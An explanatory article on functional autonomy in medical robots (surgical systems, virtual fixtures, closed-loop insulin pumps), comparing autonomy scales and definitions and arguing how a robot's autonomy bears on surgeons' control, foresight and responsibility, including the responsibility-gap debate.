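# Functional autonomy, control and responsibility for autonomous medical robots

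## Medical robots, levels of autonomy and kinds of responsibility

A medical robot is a computer-controlled machine that does physical work in a patient's care, such as a surgical system, a powered artificial leg or an assistive machine for the home. As these machines take over more of a procedure, doctors, philosophers and lawyers have asked who should be held responsible for the harm they cause. *The ethical landscape of robot-assisted surgery* (Haltaufderheide, Pfisterer-Heise and colleagues, 2025) reviews the ethical debate about surgical robots and concludes that responsibility depends above all on who had control.

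### Teleoperation and robots that do the task themselves

The most widely used surgical robot, the da Vinci, is teleoperated, meaning that its instruments only reproduce the movements of the surgeon's hands. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates such devices, describes the usual layout in *Computer-Assisted Surgical Systems*, a web page for patients and doctors. The surgeon sits at a console and sees the inside of the body through a three-dimensional endoscope. A cart beside the patient has three or four hinged arms that hold the camera and the instruments. Software may shrink the surgeon's movements or filter out a tremor, but it starts nothing on its own. *Performance and Capability Assessment in Surgical Subtask Automation* (Nagy and Haidegger, 2022) reports that by 2022 hospitals had almost 7,000 da Vinci systems and had done more than 10 million operations with them.

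The FDA adds that such a device is "not actually a robot", since it cannot operate without direct human control. Other definitions are looser. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) drew on international standards to define a robot as electrical equipment with some degree of autonomy, whose computer-controlled moving part positions or handles a surgical instrument. They count the da Vinci as a robot but leave out machines that aim radiotherapy beams, which make no incision.

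The TSolution One is a bone-milling system for hip and knee surgery. Its software designs a plan to fit the patient's anatomy, and once the surgeon has approved the plan, the robot cuts the bone. The surgeon does not guide the cutter by hand. Her remaining tasks are to judge the plan beforehand, watch the monitor and the cutting tool for problems, and override the robot if needed, with a command that stops or replaces what it is doing.

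### Six levels of autonomy

Other medical robots fall in a range between these two machines. The usual way to divide that range comes from *Medical robotics*, an editorial by Yang, Cambias and colleagues (2017) that grew out of a meeting in Washington in February 2016. Road vehicles already had official levels of automation and medical robots had none, so they proposed six levels as "one possible framework". The examples in the table are theirs.

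| Level | Name | Who does what | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No autonomy | The robot follows the user's commands | A teleoperated surgical robot |
| 1 | Robot assistance | The human has continuous control; the robot gives mechanical guidance or help | A surgical robot with virtual fixtures, which are software limits that guide an instrument along a path or keep it out of a region |
| 2 | Task autonomy | The human starts a specific task; the robot carries it out while she monitors | Suturing: the surgeon marks where the stitches go and the robot sews |
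| 3 | Conditional autonomy | The robot generates strategies; the human selects or approves one | A powered artificial leg that senses the wearer's wish to move and adjusts |
| 4 | High autonomy | The robot makes medical decisions under a qualified doctor's supervision | None; only an analogy, a "robotic resident" whom a senior surgeon oversees |
| 5 | Full autonomy | The robot performs an entire operation and needs no human | None; "science fiction" in 2017 |

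Up to level 1, the human has continuous control. From level 2 on, she has what Yang and colleagues call discrete control, in which she gives a command, the machine carries it out, and she intervenes if necessary. *Understanding the Workflows in Dynamic and Robotic Computer‐Assisted Implant Surgery* (2026) compares dental implant systems at both levels. With a level 1 system, the dentist holds the drill while a robotic arm steadies it and limits where it can go. A level 2 system drills the hole itself, following a plan made before the operation, while the dentist supervises. Some level 2 systems need the dentist to place the arm in the patient's mouth first, while others position it automatically.

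At level 3 the machine also contributes to the plan. The artificial leg is an awkward example because Yang and colleagues stress that it adjusts without the wearer's direct attention, and a wearer who isn't paying attention is hardly approving a strategy. The bone-milling robot is a clearer example. Lee and colleagues put it at level 3 because it proposes a plan for the individual patient, which the surgeon can accept or revise.

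Authors number the levels differently. Yang and colleagues place teleoperated robots at level 0. Lee and colleagues reserve level 0 for surgery without a robot and place teleoperation at level 1, so the da Vinci is level 0 in one article and level 1 in the other. Lee and colleagues also grade each device by its most autonomous function, which may not be the one in use when a patient is harmed. Authors agree more about the highest levels. Lee and colleagues found no level 4 or level 5 robot among the surgical robots the FDA had cleared by December 2023, and according to *Toward autonomous robotic-assisted and microrobotic surgery* (2026), level 5 remains out of reach.

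Yang and colleagues did not think that a device's level settles who controls it. They held that the treating physician stays in control "to a significant extent" from level 1 to level 4, with the machine filling in more or less of the detail. That is a generous description of level 4, where the robot makes medical decisions, and they give no argument for it. Others have wanted to divide the single level into parts. Nagy and Haidegger describe an international technical report on medical equipment that separates four functions: generating an option, selecting one, executing it, and monitoring the result. A person may keep one of these and hand over the other three. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* (2026), a review of how people and robots work together in hospitals, similarly proposes reporting what the robot can do separately from who sets its goals, who approves risky actions, who can override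 it and who remains accountable.

### Kinds of responsibility

"Responsible" is at least as ambiguous as "autonomous". In *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish its senses with a story about a scientist carrying a glass tube of poison. A fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, the tube breaks and her colleagues die. She is responsible only in the sense that she caused the deaths. If she belongs to a terrorist group and drops the tube on purpose, she is also morally responsible, which means she is an appropriate target for blame or punishment. In both versions, her job also gave her responsibilities, such as checking the tube for cracks and making sure the room was sealed.

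Duties of this last sort make up *prospective responsibility*, which covers what someone has to do before and during a procedure. In the literature that Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed, a surgeon who uses a robot is responsible for deciding whether to offer a robotic operation at all, ensuring proper conditions for the patient's consent, knowing the problems peculiar to the device, and being able and ready to take full control when it fails. *Retrospective responsibility* begins once harm has occurred and covers answerability, blame and liability for that harm.

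A person or company can be liable for harm without being morally to blame for it. Moral blame is a judgement that a person acted wrongly and had no adequate excuse, while liability is the legal duty to compensate for harm. Suppose that a bone-milling robot cuts too deep because of a manufacturing defect that no inspection would have caught. The manufacturer may have to compensate the patient even though no employee did anything blameworthy. The surgeon has met her prospective duties if she checked the plan and watched the cut, but not if she left the room during it.

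A robot cannot pay for damage it causes. In *Legal, regulatory, and ethical frameworks for development of standards in artificial intelligence*, O'Sullivan, Nevejans and colleagues (2019) explain that under current law the manufacturer is liable if the robot was defective, the operator if they misused it or made a medical error, and whoever maintained or adjusted it if the failure arose from that work. A court has to know what happened to choose among the three, so they discuss fitting surgical robots with something like an aircraft's flight recorder, which would store the machine's inputs, internal states and outputs. They warn that even a complete recording may not explain the behaviour of a very complex system.

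### Control, knowledge and the responsibility gap

Philosophers usually hold that a person can rightly be blamed for an action only if she had enough control over it and knew enough about what she was doing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Epistemic Condition for Moral Responsibility* (2018) treats these two conditions as jointly sufficient. In its example, John presses a button on a wall. The button starts a treadmill on which Mary is standing, and she falls and breaks her arm. Nobody forced John to press it, so the control condition gives him no excuse. But if he thought the button was a light switch, he did not know what he was doing, and it seems wrong to blame him for the broken arm.

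John's responsibility depends largely on why he did not know. He may have thrown away the gym's instruction booklet unread, or ignored a sign above the button that warned of the treadmill. Most philosophers accept that ignorance does not fully excuse people who are at fault for it. Many also hold that responsibility for a consequence requires only that it was reasonably foreseeable, so John need not have pictured the broken arm if he could have been expected to see that someone might get hurt.

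Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023), in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI*, apply both conditions to medicine and add a matching rule for control. A person who could not control the outcome escapes responsibility only if the inability was not her own fault. This rule matters in surgery, where Yang and colleagues expected that surgeons' dexterity and basic skills might decline as robots took over the handwork. A surgeon who can no longer finish an operation by hand when the robot stops has lost some control. Whether she has an excuse would depend on why she lost it, for example whether she neglected to practise or her hospital gave her no chance to.

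A *responsibility gap* occurs when someone suffers harm for which nobody can fairly be held responsible. Andreas Matthias brought the term into the debate about machines in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which concerns machines that keep learning while in use. If neither the maker nor the operator can predict or control what such a machine will do, both of the classic conditions for responsibility appear to fail. Lang and colleagues give a medical case involving software rather than a robot. A radiologist suspects that a tumour is malignant, but an AI system with a better record than his own classifies it as benign, so he defers to it and orders no biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. The radiologist was the last human to decide, yet he had good grounds for trusting the system over himself and could not see how it had reached its result. Philosophers dispute whether such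 cases are true responsibility gaps.

Lauwaert and Oimann distinguish a responsibility gap from two similar situations. Someone who steps in chewing gum will probably never find out who dropped it, but a culprit exists. When the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise* capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people, a crew member had left the doors open, someone else had failed to check them, and the designers had also made mistakes. Many people were responsible, and the difficulty was dividing the responsibility among them. In a gap, there is no culprit to find and no responsibility to divide. Haltaufderheide and colleagues define a gap a little more loosely, as a situation in which "no addressee of a moral claim can be determined", which, read literally, would include the chewing gum case. The stricter definition is more useful for robots, because responsibility for an injury that involves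 a surgeon, a hospital, a manufacturer and a maintenance firm may be very hard to sort out even when there is no gap.

People still have duties when no one can fairly be blamed for a harm. Lauwaert and Oimann argue that developers of a machine whose decisions they cannot fully predict must think harder than other engineers about what it might do. Prospective responsibility can therefore grow where retrospective blame is hardest to assign.

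### The claim and the review behind it

Haltaufderheide and colleagues argue that questions of responsibility depend mainly on whether a person can exert "normatively meaningful control" over the device, and that this ability is closely connected with the device's level of autonomy. By autonomy they mean a functional capacity, not "a moral good worthy of protection". They use the philosopher Sven Nyholm's definition of autonomy as the degree to which a device can represent its surroundings and decide how to reach a goal that someone has set for it.

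The second part prevents readers from confusing a robot's autonomy with a patient's, which is easy to do in medical ethics. A patient's autonomy is her capacity to govern herself by her own reasons, and others have a duty to respect it, so a surgeon who operates on her against her refusal wrongs her. A robot's autonomy creates no such duty. A surgeon who presses the stop button on a bone mill does not wrong the mill, however sophisticated it is.

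The first part, that responsibility depends on normatively meaningful control, is harder to assess because it comes close to being true by definition. Normatively meaningful control is the kind of control that justifies holding the person who has it responsible. We therefore learn little from the claim until someone specifies, without relying on the idea of responsibility, what a surgeon must be able to see, understand and do to have such control. A claim that specified this could turn out to be false.

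In January 2023 the review team searched eight databases, including medical, engineering and philosophical ones, and retrieved 1,723 records, or 955 after removing duplicates. Two team members screened these independently, read 160 in full and kept 66, published between 2000 and 2022. They classed 21 of the 66 as higher quality, meaning peer-reviewed and with some richness of content, and gave these more weight. Forty-five of the publications came from medicine and only ten from ethics and neighbouring fields. Responsibility and control was one of seven themes, which also included harms and benefits, surgical training, and money.

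The team excluded papers that dealt only with hypothetical machines, such as fully autonomous surgeons. They had planned to sort the rest by Yang and colleagues' levels of autonomy, but this was difficult because many authors described devices' capabilities only loosely. Instead, the team checked whether a paper named a real device or a real case and, when in doubt, whether the features it described fell between levels 0 and 2. This restriction kept out speculation, but it also means that claims about how responsibility changes as autonomy increases are based on papers about machines with rather little autonomy.

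A systematic review in ethics collects arguments, so it can show that many authors share a premise but not that the premise is true. This differs from a medical review that pools twenty trials of a drug, each of which has measured something about the drug. For the sentence on meaningful control, Haltaufderheide and colleagues cite just two of their 66 publications, both from the higher-quality group. They acknowledge that no agreed standard exists for grading normative writing and that very little of their material came from outside the West. The review does establish that the claim has a recognised place in the debate over existing surgical robots.

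The claim has to be checked by other means. Philosophers can test the link between responsibility and control and explain what makes control meaningful. Device reviews and laboratory trials show which decisions robots make on their own, and experiments on human supervisors measure whether a person nominally in charge notices an error and acts in time. Surveys show whom people hold responsible, which may differ from who should be held responsible. Incident reports, court cases and statutes bear on what has gone wrong with real machines and who has had to pay.

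## What functional autonomy means and how it has been defined

Haltaufderheide and colleagues define functional autonomy in terms of representing the surroundings and deciding how to reach a "predefined goal". They take this definition from Nyholm's 2020 book *Humans and Robots*, but they paraphrase it without a page number, so some of the wording may be theirs. Nyholm does not insist on exact definitions in the book, and Durt (2022) objects in a review that Nyholm mentions several general definitions of a robot and settles on none. Nyholm had already worked out many of the underlying ideas in a 2017 article on self-driving cars and military robots.

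### The parts of Nyholm's definition

The bone-milling robot represents its surroundings in the sense that its software holds a model of the patient's bone and the cutter's position relative to it. The model can be wrong. If the leg shifts and the software does not register the movement, the robot will cut accurately according to its model but in the wrong place.

The robot also decides on the means, because its software computes the cutter's path. A factory drill that repeats a stored path makes no decisions. "Decide" here means to select one of several possible courses of action by computation, and does not imply consciousness.

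The surgeon sets the goal, which is a cavity that fits the implant. A device can therefore have a great deal of functional autonomy without choosing its own goals. Autonomy is also a matter of degree, since a mill that plans a new path when the bone moves has more of it than one that stops and waits for the surgeon. However, the definition provides no unit for measuring autonomy, and it combines two abilities, representing and deciding, that need not increase together.

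### From sorting objects to answering criticism

Nyholm (2017), in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems*, classifies agents by what they can do and leaves aside whether they have intentions. He starts with an imaginary robot from the philosopher Philip Pettit's work on group agency. The robot moves around a room looking for objects of a certain shape. When it finds one, it puts it in a bucket, and otherwise it keeps moving. This is about as simple as agency gets, because the robot pursues a goal and responds to its environment while doing so, but may be unable to do anything else. Nyholm then adds capacities one at a time, each within some limited domain:

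1. *Basic agency* is pursuing goals on the basis of representations.
2. *Principled agency* is doing so within rules, as a footballer tries to score without handling the ball.
3. *Supervised and deferential agency* is principled agency under an authority who can stop the agent or take over.
4. *Responsible agency* requires the ability to understand criticism of one's conduct, and to defend or change that conduct in reply.

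An automated car has the first three. It navigates using its sensors and an internal model, it keeps to traffic rules, and the person inside or the engineers who monitor and update it can intervene. But it cannot discuss the reasons for what it did. Nyholm compares the car to a small child, who can follow rules under supervision, and in far more domains than the car, but cannot yet argue about them. A robot that sews up a wound while a surgeon watches would be in the same class as the car if its software also kept the needle out of certain regions.

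The child also helps to explain the phrase "predefined goal". A child playing with toys under a parent's eye is doing what the child wants. If the parent tells the child to rake leaves and watches to see that it happens properly, the child may do most of the work, but the goal is the parent's. Cars are always in the second position, since no car decides that it needs groceries. (Nyholm goes on to argue from this that humans remain responsible for what such machines do.)

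Nyholm's list ranks how sophisticated an agent is, not how autonomous it is, and in 2017 he denied that cars and military robots act independently at all. The list therefore places a robot with a supervisor above one that merely follows rules, although most engineers would say that a supervisor makes a robot less autonomous. The 2020 definition corresponds roughly to the first item on the list, but adds a choice of means and allows for degrees of autonomy. Pettit's robot already has a little functional autonomy by that definition.

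### Rival definitions

*A survey of ontology-enabled processes for dependable robot autonomy* (Aguado, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) uses a definition from robotics that Beer, Fisk and Rogers proposed in 2014. By their account, a robot is autonomous to the degree that it can perceive its surroundings, work out a plan from what it perceives and physically carry that plan out in pursuit of a goal, with nobody controlling it from outside. Because this definition requires action, a navigation program that maps a tumour and works out the best route to it, but moves nothing, has no autonomy under it, though it seems to have some in Nyholm's sense.

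Beer and her co-authors also allow the robot to create its own goal, which Nyholm's definition appears to rule out. Funk and Coeckelbergh (2020), in *(Technical) Autonomy as Concept in Robot Ethics*, give the example of a social robot that detects that its user often forgets the house key and starts playing memory games with him. Nobody told it to train his memory, but somebody built it to help him, and the memory games are a means to that goal. A surgical robot with instructions to remove a tumour might likewise "create" the goal of clearing blood from the camera's view. The two definitions therefore differ less than they appear to, because whether a machine sets goals or only chooses means depends a good deal on how broadly we describe the goal it started with.

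The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), which publishes standards for electrical equipment, defined autonomy differently. According to Nagy and Haidegger, an international robot vocabulary introduced the term "degree of autonomy" in 1994, but a proper definition came only decades later, in the IEC's technical report 60601-4-1 on medical equipment. The report lists four functions, which are generating, selecting, executing and monitoring an option. In suturing, these would be proposing where the stitches could go, choosing one of the proposals, sewing, and checking that the wound has closed. This definition doesn't involve representations, but it includes monitoring, which Nyholm's leaves out and which matters a great deal to a surgeon who has to notice when something goes wrong.

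Kim, Anthis and Sebo (2024), in *A Taxonomy of Robot Autonomy for Human-Robot Interaction*, looked at how researchers actually use the word. They reviewed 500 papers from four leading conferences and journals. In 238 of them "autonomous" was only a label, as in "autonomous robot", with no definition. Another 235 stated or implied a definition, but only 98 stated one outright. From these papers and the literature on human autonomy, Kim and colleagues derived six forms:

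| Form | What it concerns | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Operational | How little a human operator is involved while the robot runs | 178 |
| Shared | Human and robot both contribute to pursuing a goal | 49 |
| Cognitive | Mental abilities that the robot displays, such as moral judgement | 34 |
| Non-deterministic | Human involvement before the robot runs | 18 |
| Physical | Autonomy that the robot expresses physically | 4 |
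| Intentional | How far the robot itself pursues goals while it runs | 3 |

A paper could fall under more than one form. Most papers were classified by only one researcher, after four had agreed on the procedure using a sample of 40, so the small counts are rough. Intentional autonomy, the closest of the six forms to Nyholm's definition, is the rarest. When an ethicist cites an engineering paper about "more autonomous" robots, the phrase most likely means that the operator does less.

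Mixing the forms of autonomy can make findings seem contradictory. Kim and colleagues cite one study in which people trusted a robot more when it had more autonomy, and another in which they trusted it less. They propose that both findings may be correct, because the first study seems to have measured how seldom a human intervened and the second how intelligent the robot appeared.

The 2026 review *Toward Autonomous Clinics* ties autonomy even less closely to the machine alone. It defines autonomy as the ability of the whole "human–AI–robot system" to interpret a clinical situation, reason about it, act or recommend an action, and escalate uncertainty to a person. A robot that stops and calls the surgeon when its sensor readings conflict may be contributing to autonomy under this definition, though it is losing some under the operational one. The review grades systems on four dimensions so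 that a single label does not hide such differences.

### Four devices

The definitions are easier to compare when applied to particular machines, such as a teleoperated arm and a virtual fixture that keeps a surgeon's instrument behind a boundary. A thermostat, which switches the heating on when a room falls below a set temperature, is a useful contrast.

A closed-loop insulin pump, which many people with type 1 diabetes wear, is more complicated. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, a program calculates how much insulin the wearer needs, and the pump delivers it. In the common "hybrid" systems, the wearer still enters the carbohydrate in each meal, but between meals and overnight the program changes the dose without anyone's approval, working towards a glucose target set by the wearer, a doctor or the manufacturer. Whether the pump is a robot is debatable, but it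 is a good test because it acts on a patient's body for hours while the only person supervising it may be asleep.

Kim and colleagues themselves class teleoperated robots as low in operational autonomy. The other entries are inferences from the wording of the definitions.

| Device | Nyholm's definition | Sensing, planning and acting | The IEC's four functions | Operational autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
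| Thermostat | Little or none, depending on whether a temperature reading is a representation | Senses and acts, but does not plan | Selects on or off, executes and monitors; the maker fixed the options | High |
| Teleoperated arm | Almost none; the surgeon chooses every movement | Almost none; control is external | The surgeon generates, selects and monitors; the arm helps to execute | Low |
| Virtual fixture | Represents a boundary but chooses no route to a goal | Senses and acts, with little or no planning | Monitors position and removes options; the surgeon does the rest | Low |
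| Insulin pump between meals | Substantial, within one narrow task | All three, if calculating a dose is planning | All four, though the wearer can monitor too | High |

The thermostat and the pump have the same operational autonomy, since neither needs an operator from one minute to the next. None of the four definitions accounts for the difference in harm between a wrong decision by the thermostat, which makes a room cold, and an overdose of insulin, which can kill.

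The virtual fixture is harder to classify. It has little operational autonomy because the surgeon moves the instrument throughout, and little functional autonomy under Nyholm's definition because it does not choose a path. Yet it can stop the surgeon's hand, and if the software has put the boundary a few millimetres out of place, it may keep her from tissue she needs to reach. The fixture has the rules that belong to principled agency in Nyholm's list but lacks the goal that basic agency requires, and the list has no category for that combination. *Toward Autonomous Clinics* includes virtual fixtures among the methods that let a robot steady or limit movement while clinicians keep authority over the situation. That is right if the surgeon can switch the fixture off. If she cannot, the fixture can reduce her control even though it has very little functional autonomy.

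Even the teleoperated arm is not a simple case. Haltaufderheide and colleagues give Nyholm's definition of functional autonomy, but they also describe it as "active potential", with the suppression of hand tremor as an example. A tremor filter alters the surgeon's movements, but a basic one removes small, rapid movements in the same way whatever is in front of the instrument. It neither represents the surroundings nor decides how to reach a goal. "Active potential" is therefore broader than Nyholm's definition, and Haltaufderheide and colleagues use both without noting the difference.

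### Does autonomy require a representation?

Some devices respond to the world without building a model of it. For example, a robot holding an ultrasound probe against a patient's abdomen could press harder when the contact force drops and ease off when it rises. If Nyholm's definition requires an internal model of the surroundings, this robot has no autonomy under that definition, even if it works well without human help.

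Engineers have a definition that would include the thermostat. *Integrations between Autonomous Systems and Modern Computing Techniques* reports that a system can count as autonomous relative to certain goals and uncertainties if it achieves those goals, under those uncertainties, without outside intervention. The article adds that such systems are "situated", meaning that they deal with the world around them and not with abstract descriptions of it. The thermostat meets this definition for the goal of keeping a room at 20 degrees in changing weather. It doesn't if the heater is too weak to keep the room warm when someone leaves a window open in January.

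One way to save Nyholm's definition is to read "representation" weakly, as any internal state that stands for something outside the device and can misrepresent it. Aguado and colleagues come close to this reading when they describe a sensor's output as giving rise to a "percept", a kind of belief in the system's model, which can be about temperature, for example. On this reading, the ultrasound robot represents contact force and the objection no longer applies, but almost anything else with a sensor also qualifies.

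That drawback may be acceptable. Goodrich and colleagues use two toasters to explain a common distinction between automation and autonomy. The automated toaster heats every slice for the same time and may burn some of the bread. The autonomous one senses how brown the toast is and stops at the right point. The weak reading makes the same distinction, so the second toaster and a surgical robot both count as autonomous and differ in how much they decide.

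The strong reading has a worse problem, because it separates insulin pumps by how they calculate the dose. Some calculate it mainly from how far glucose is from the target and how it has been changing, while others use a mathematical model to predict future glucose levels. Only the predictive pumps would then clearly have functional autonomy, although both kinds give insulin through the night without consulting anyone. The wearer's control depends on whether she can foresee, notice and stop a wrong dose, which the type of calculation may affect but doesn't determine. The weak reading is therefore more useful if functional autonomy is supposed to bear on responsibility.

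### One scale or several

The insulin pump is hard to place on a single scale of autonomy, though Nyholm's "degree" and the six levels of autonomy for medical robots both suggest one. Its level seems high because it chooses doses that nobody approves one by one, but low because it performs a single narrow task that someone else has set.

Kim and colleagues place human and robot involvement on separate axes. They object to the assumption, built into single scales, that the two must add up to a fixed total, so that 90% human involvement leaves 10% for the robot. A teleoperated robot and a swarm of drones both need a lot of human involvement, but the drones also do a lot towards the goal themselves, while the teleoperated robot would sit idle without its operator. The two would get the same score on a scale that measures only the operator's work.

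Nagy and Haidegger separate autonomy from difficulty. They adapt a framework for unmanned vehicles from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which scores independence from humans, the complexity of the environment and the complexity of the mission. In their surgical version, environments range from a plastic training model to living tissue that moves and changes shape, and tasks range from moving rings between pegs to stopping acute bleeding. A robot that moves rings on a training board without help could score high for autonomy, but the score would be little evidence that it could stop a patient's haemorrhage.

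Aguado and colleagues also mention their own laboratory's view of autonomy as a relationship between a system, a task and a context. This view fits the pump well. The same pump has more autonomy at three in the morning than at dinner, when it depends on the wearer to tell it what she is eating, so there is no good answer to how autonomous it is in itself.

A single scale lets a hospital or regulator compare many devices quickly, while a profile with four or more entries is harder to rank. But the objection holds against any argument that needs more precision. Haltaufderheide and colleagues write that control is closely connected with a device's level of autonomy, though this connection could depend on several different capacities. A surgeon who lets the robot choose the stitches but watches each one is in a different position from a surgeon who chooses them and then looks away, even though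 both might well have handed over the same number of the IEC's four functions.

### Unpredictable machines

People often confuse unpredictability with autonomy in machines. Avila Negri (2021), in *Robot as Legal Person*, finds this confusion in the debate that followed a 2017 European Parliament resolution, which suggested a special legal status for the most complex robots. Some participants argue that the law should recognise robots as persons because they now behave in ways nobody anticipated. Avila Negri replies that machines under direct human control can also produce unpredictable results. A damaged cable might make a teleoperated arm jerk sideways, but that movement would not show that the arm was autonomous.

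Nyholm gives a similar example, in which someone chooses to use equipment that runs on a randomising algorithm, knowing that it is dangerous and that she cannot predict or control it. The equipment is as unpredictable as a machine can be, yet it has no significant autonomy, and Nyholm thinks we can sensibly hold her responsible for the harm it does.

Functional autonomy often makes results more predictable. A person using a thermostat can predict roughly how warm the room will be tonight without knowing when the heating will switch on. An insulin pump that works well keeps the wearer's glucose steadier by varying the dose in ways she could not have listed in advance. It therefore helps to distinguish unpredictable steps from unpredictable outcomes. A surgeon may not mind being unable to predict the exact path of a suturing needle if she can predict that it will stay out of the artery.

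Surprise also depends on the observer, since a movement that surprises a nurse may be routine to the programmer. Avila Negri grants that even programmers cannot foresee everything a robot will do as it interacts with its environment, but points out that people can still foresee the risks of using a surgical robot in a particular setting. So unpredictability cannot define autonomy. It remains important because what a person could have foreseen affects whether we can blame her, and a device that keeps learning while in use may be both autonomous and hard to predict.

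### Moral autonomy

"Autonomy" comes from the Greek words for "self" and "law", and for most of its history the word has applied to people and states. In *Moral Agents or Mindless Machines?*, Tollon discusses Deborah Johnson and Merel Noorman's distinction between an engineering sense of autonomy, in which a system operates independently of human control, and a moral sense, in which someone freely chooses how to act. A traffic light and a police officer directing traffic perform the same function, but only the officer has autonomy in the moral sense.

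Kant gave the moral sense of autonomy its most demanding form. Kim and colleagues summarise his view as holding that a person is autonomous when she freely follows the universal moral law and is not governed by outside authority or her own inclinations. Avila Negri describes this as a break with the idea that morality is obedience, since each person becomes her own legislator, and adds that no existing robot meets this description. Nyholm notes that Kantians would add to his list of agents one that acts on principles it has adopted because they could be laws for everyone, but he deliberately leaves it out because his questions about cars and weapons do not need it.

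A patient can have the right to decide about her own treatment without being autonomous in Kant's sense. If she refuses a robotic operation because the machine frightens her, she may be acting from inclination, and so not autonomously on Kant's account. Her surgeon must still respect the refusal, provided she is capable of making the decision. The "hierarchical" model, which Kim and colleagues also describe, fits medical practice better. It requires that a person be able to reflect on her desires and endorse or reject them. The frightened patient might wish she were not afraid and go ahead with the operation, or she might decide her fear is reasonable.

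Both versions require others to respect a capacity. *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* distinguishes the capacities that make up human autonomy from the resources a person needs to use them. Humans need oxygen to live, and so to be autonomous, but access to oxygen is not part of autonomy itself. The same is true of insulin, so depending on a pump to stay alive does not reduce a patient's right to decide. Independence, which is most of what engineers measure, is therefore a poor guide to the capacity that deserves respect. A patient who cannot eat, wash or move without help has full moral autonomy if her mind is clear, while a robot vacuum cleaner has none, even though it can work for hours without help.

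Functional and moral autonomy can also be separated more radically. *The foundational role of autonomy for brain-computer interfaces* argues that autonomy is something that exists between at least two beings who recognise each other as autonomous, not a list of properties. If so, adding sensors and better planning to a robot would never by itself give it moral autonomy. The account has trouble with unconscious patients, though. A woman under anaesthetic recognises nobody, but her surgeon is still bound by the refusal she signed that morning. Defenders would presumably reply that the earlier recognition still holds. The distinction between functional and moral autonomy does not depend on this account.

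Tollon would prefer to stop using the word "autonomy" for machines. He argues that even the engineering sense misdescribes how people develop these systems, and that the moral sense brings in unresolved disputes about free will. Those disputes are a good reason to keep the two senses separate. But dropping the word would not resolve the difficulties with fixtures and pumps, because they would return as soon as anyone asked how "independent" the device was. Standards for medical equipment also already use the word. Adding the adjective "functional" achieves most of what Tollon wants by separating the engineering sense from the moral one.

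The two concepts are distinct, but they can affect each other. *Ethical governance of AI-based humanoid carebots* describes a central concern of robot ethics as how far a robot can operate unsupervised without diminishing human autonomy. John Sullins, whose work Haltaufderheide and colleagues reviewed, warns of "reverse adoption", in which people adapt to a device's requirements and no longer use it for their own ends. An insulin pump that lets its wearer sleep through the night gives her more freedom to live as she chooses. But if it wakes her with alarms and ties her meals to its settings, she may start to arrange her life around the pump, even though it officially serves only her goals.

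## Philosophical arguments for tying responsibility to control

A surgeon owes a robot no respect for its functional autonomy, but that autonomy may still affect whom we can fairly blame when the robot injures a patient. The usual argument for a connection runs through the surgeon's control over what happens. In outline:

1. It is fair to blame a person for a harm only if she had enough control over it and could have foreseen it, or if she lacked control or foresight through her own fault.
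2. A robot with functional autonomy makes some choices that the surgeon would otherwise have made herself.
3. Handing over those choices changes what she can control and foresee.
4. So the robot's functional autonomy bears on her responsibility, by way of her control and her knowledge.

This argument does not depend on the robot's moral standing. Suppose a hospital locks the heating panel in an operating theatre, so the anaesthetist can no longer warm the room, and a patient becomes dangerously cold. The anaesthetist has an excuse she would have lacked before the panel was locked, and we can see why without thinking that the panel has rights or a will. A robot that chooses where the stitches go could give a surgeon the same kind of excuse.

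*Responsible use of AI and robotics in medicine*, an article for ear, nose and throat doctors, makes medical responsibility depend mainly on how much control someone had over the outcome and how foreseeable the consequences were. It leaves final responsibility with the treating doctor, who chooses the system and interprets its results. But it also holds that doctors are not answerable for unforeseeable malfunctions or for opaque AI processes they cannot influence. These positions are consistent only if "final responsibility" means a duty to choose and interpret carefully, not blame for whatever follows.

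Battaglia (2026) explains in *Personal Autonomy and Autonomous Systems* why the robot cannot take over the responsibility along with the task. She draws on John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who argue that responsibility requires the capacity to weigh reasons and act on them. A robot lacks that capacity and, like Nyholm's automated car, cannot answer criticism. Her main subject is weapons, but the point applies equally to a bone mill. Her argument leaves open the possibility that nobody is responsible for a choice that a robot takes over.

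### The responsibility gap argument

*The Role of Humans in Surgery Automation* (Fosch-Villaronga, Khanna and colleagues, 2022) summarises Matthias's conclusion about learning machines, which is that if a robot can change the rules by which it acts, humans have no reason to answer for what it then does.

Robert Sparrow argued in 2007 that autonomous weapons create the same problem. In Nyholm's account, Sparrow rules out every candidate for responsibility. The programmers could not fully control or predict the weapon. The commanding officers' orders did not fully determine what it did. Sparrow thinks the weapon acted for its own reasons, but it cannot suffer, so punishing it would be pointless.

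In a medical version, a suturing robot might revise its technique after each patient and one day stitch through a ureter, the tube from the kidney to the bladder. Its developers did not program that technique, and the surgeon only instructed it to close the wound. We would blame a human surgeon who carelessly made the same stitch, but here we seem to have no one to blame.

The word "fully" makes Sparrow's argument look stronger than it is. Fair blame requires enough control, which a person can have without determining every detail. A senior surgeon who lets a trainee close a wound doesn't determine the stitches, yet she is at fault if she knew the trainee wasn't ready. Sparrow could reply that if the senior surgeon did nothing wrong, there is still the trainee to blame. This difference between a trainee and a robot matters only when every human involved has a good excuse. The gap argument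 therefore needs a much stronger premise than the four-step argument, namely that the robot's autonomy leaves *everyone* without enough control or foresight.

Whether that premise holds depends on the device. *A Taxonomy of Ethical, Legal and Social Implications of Wearable Robots* mentions Matthias's gap in relation to powered wearable devices. It also reports the reply that humans should keep full responsibility as long as a device's autonomous features are limited and mainly subordinate to human control, as they are in current wearable robots. Lauwaert and Oimann go further and deny that autonomous AI creates a responsibility gap.

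### Nyholm's reply

Nyholm objects to the picture of a robot acting alone, arguing that current robots collaborate with humans who set the goals, supervise the work and can stop it. His main example, a bank robbery, shows that whoever does most of the work need not be the one responsible. An adult and a child rob a bank on the adult's initiative. The child carries the gun and does most of the work, while the adult supervises and would give orders if necessary. We hold the adult responsible, because the adult started and managed the robbery and is the only fully responsible agent of the two.

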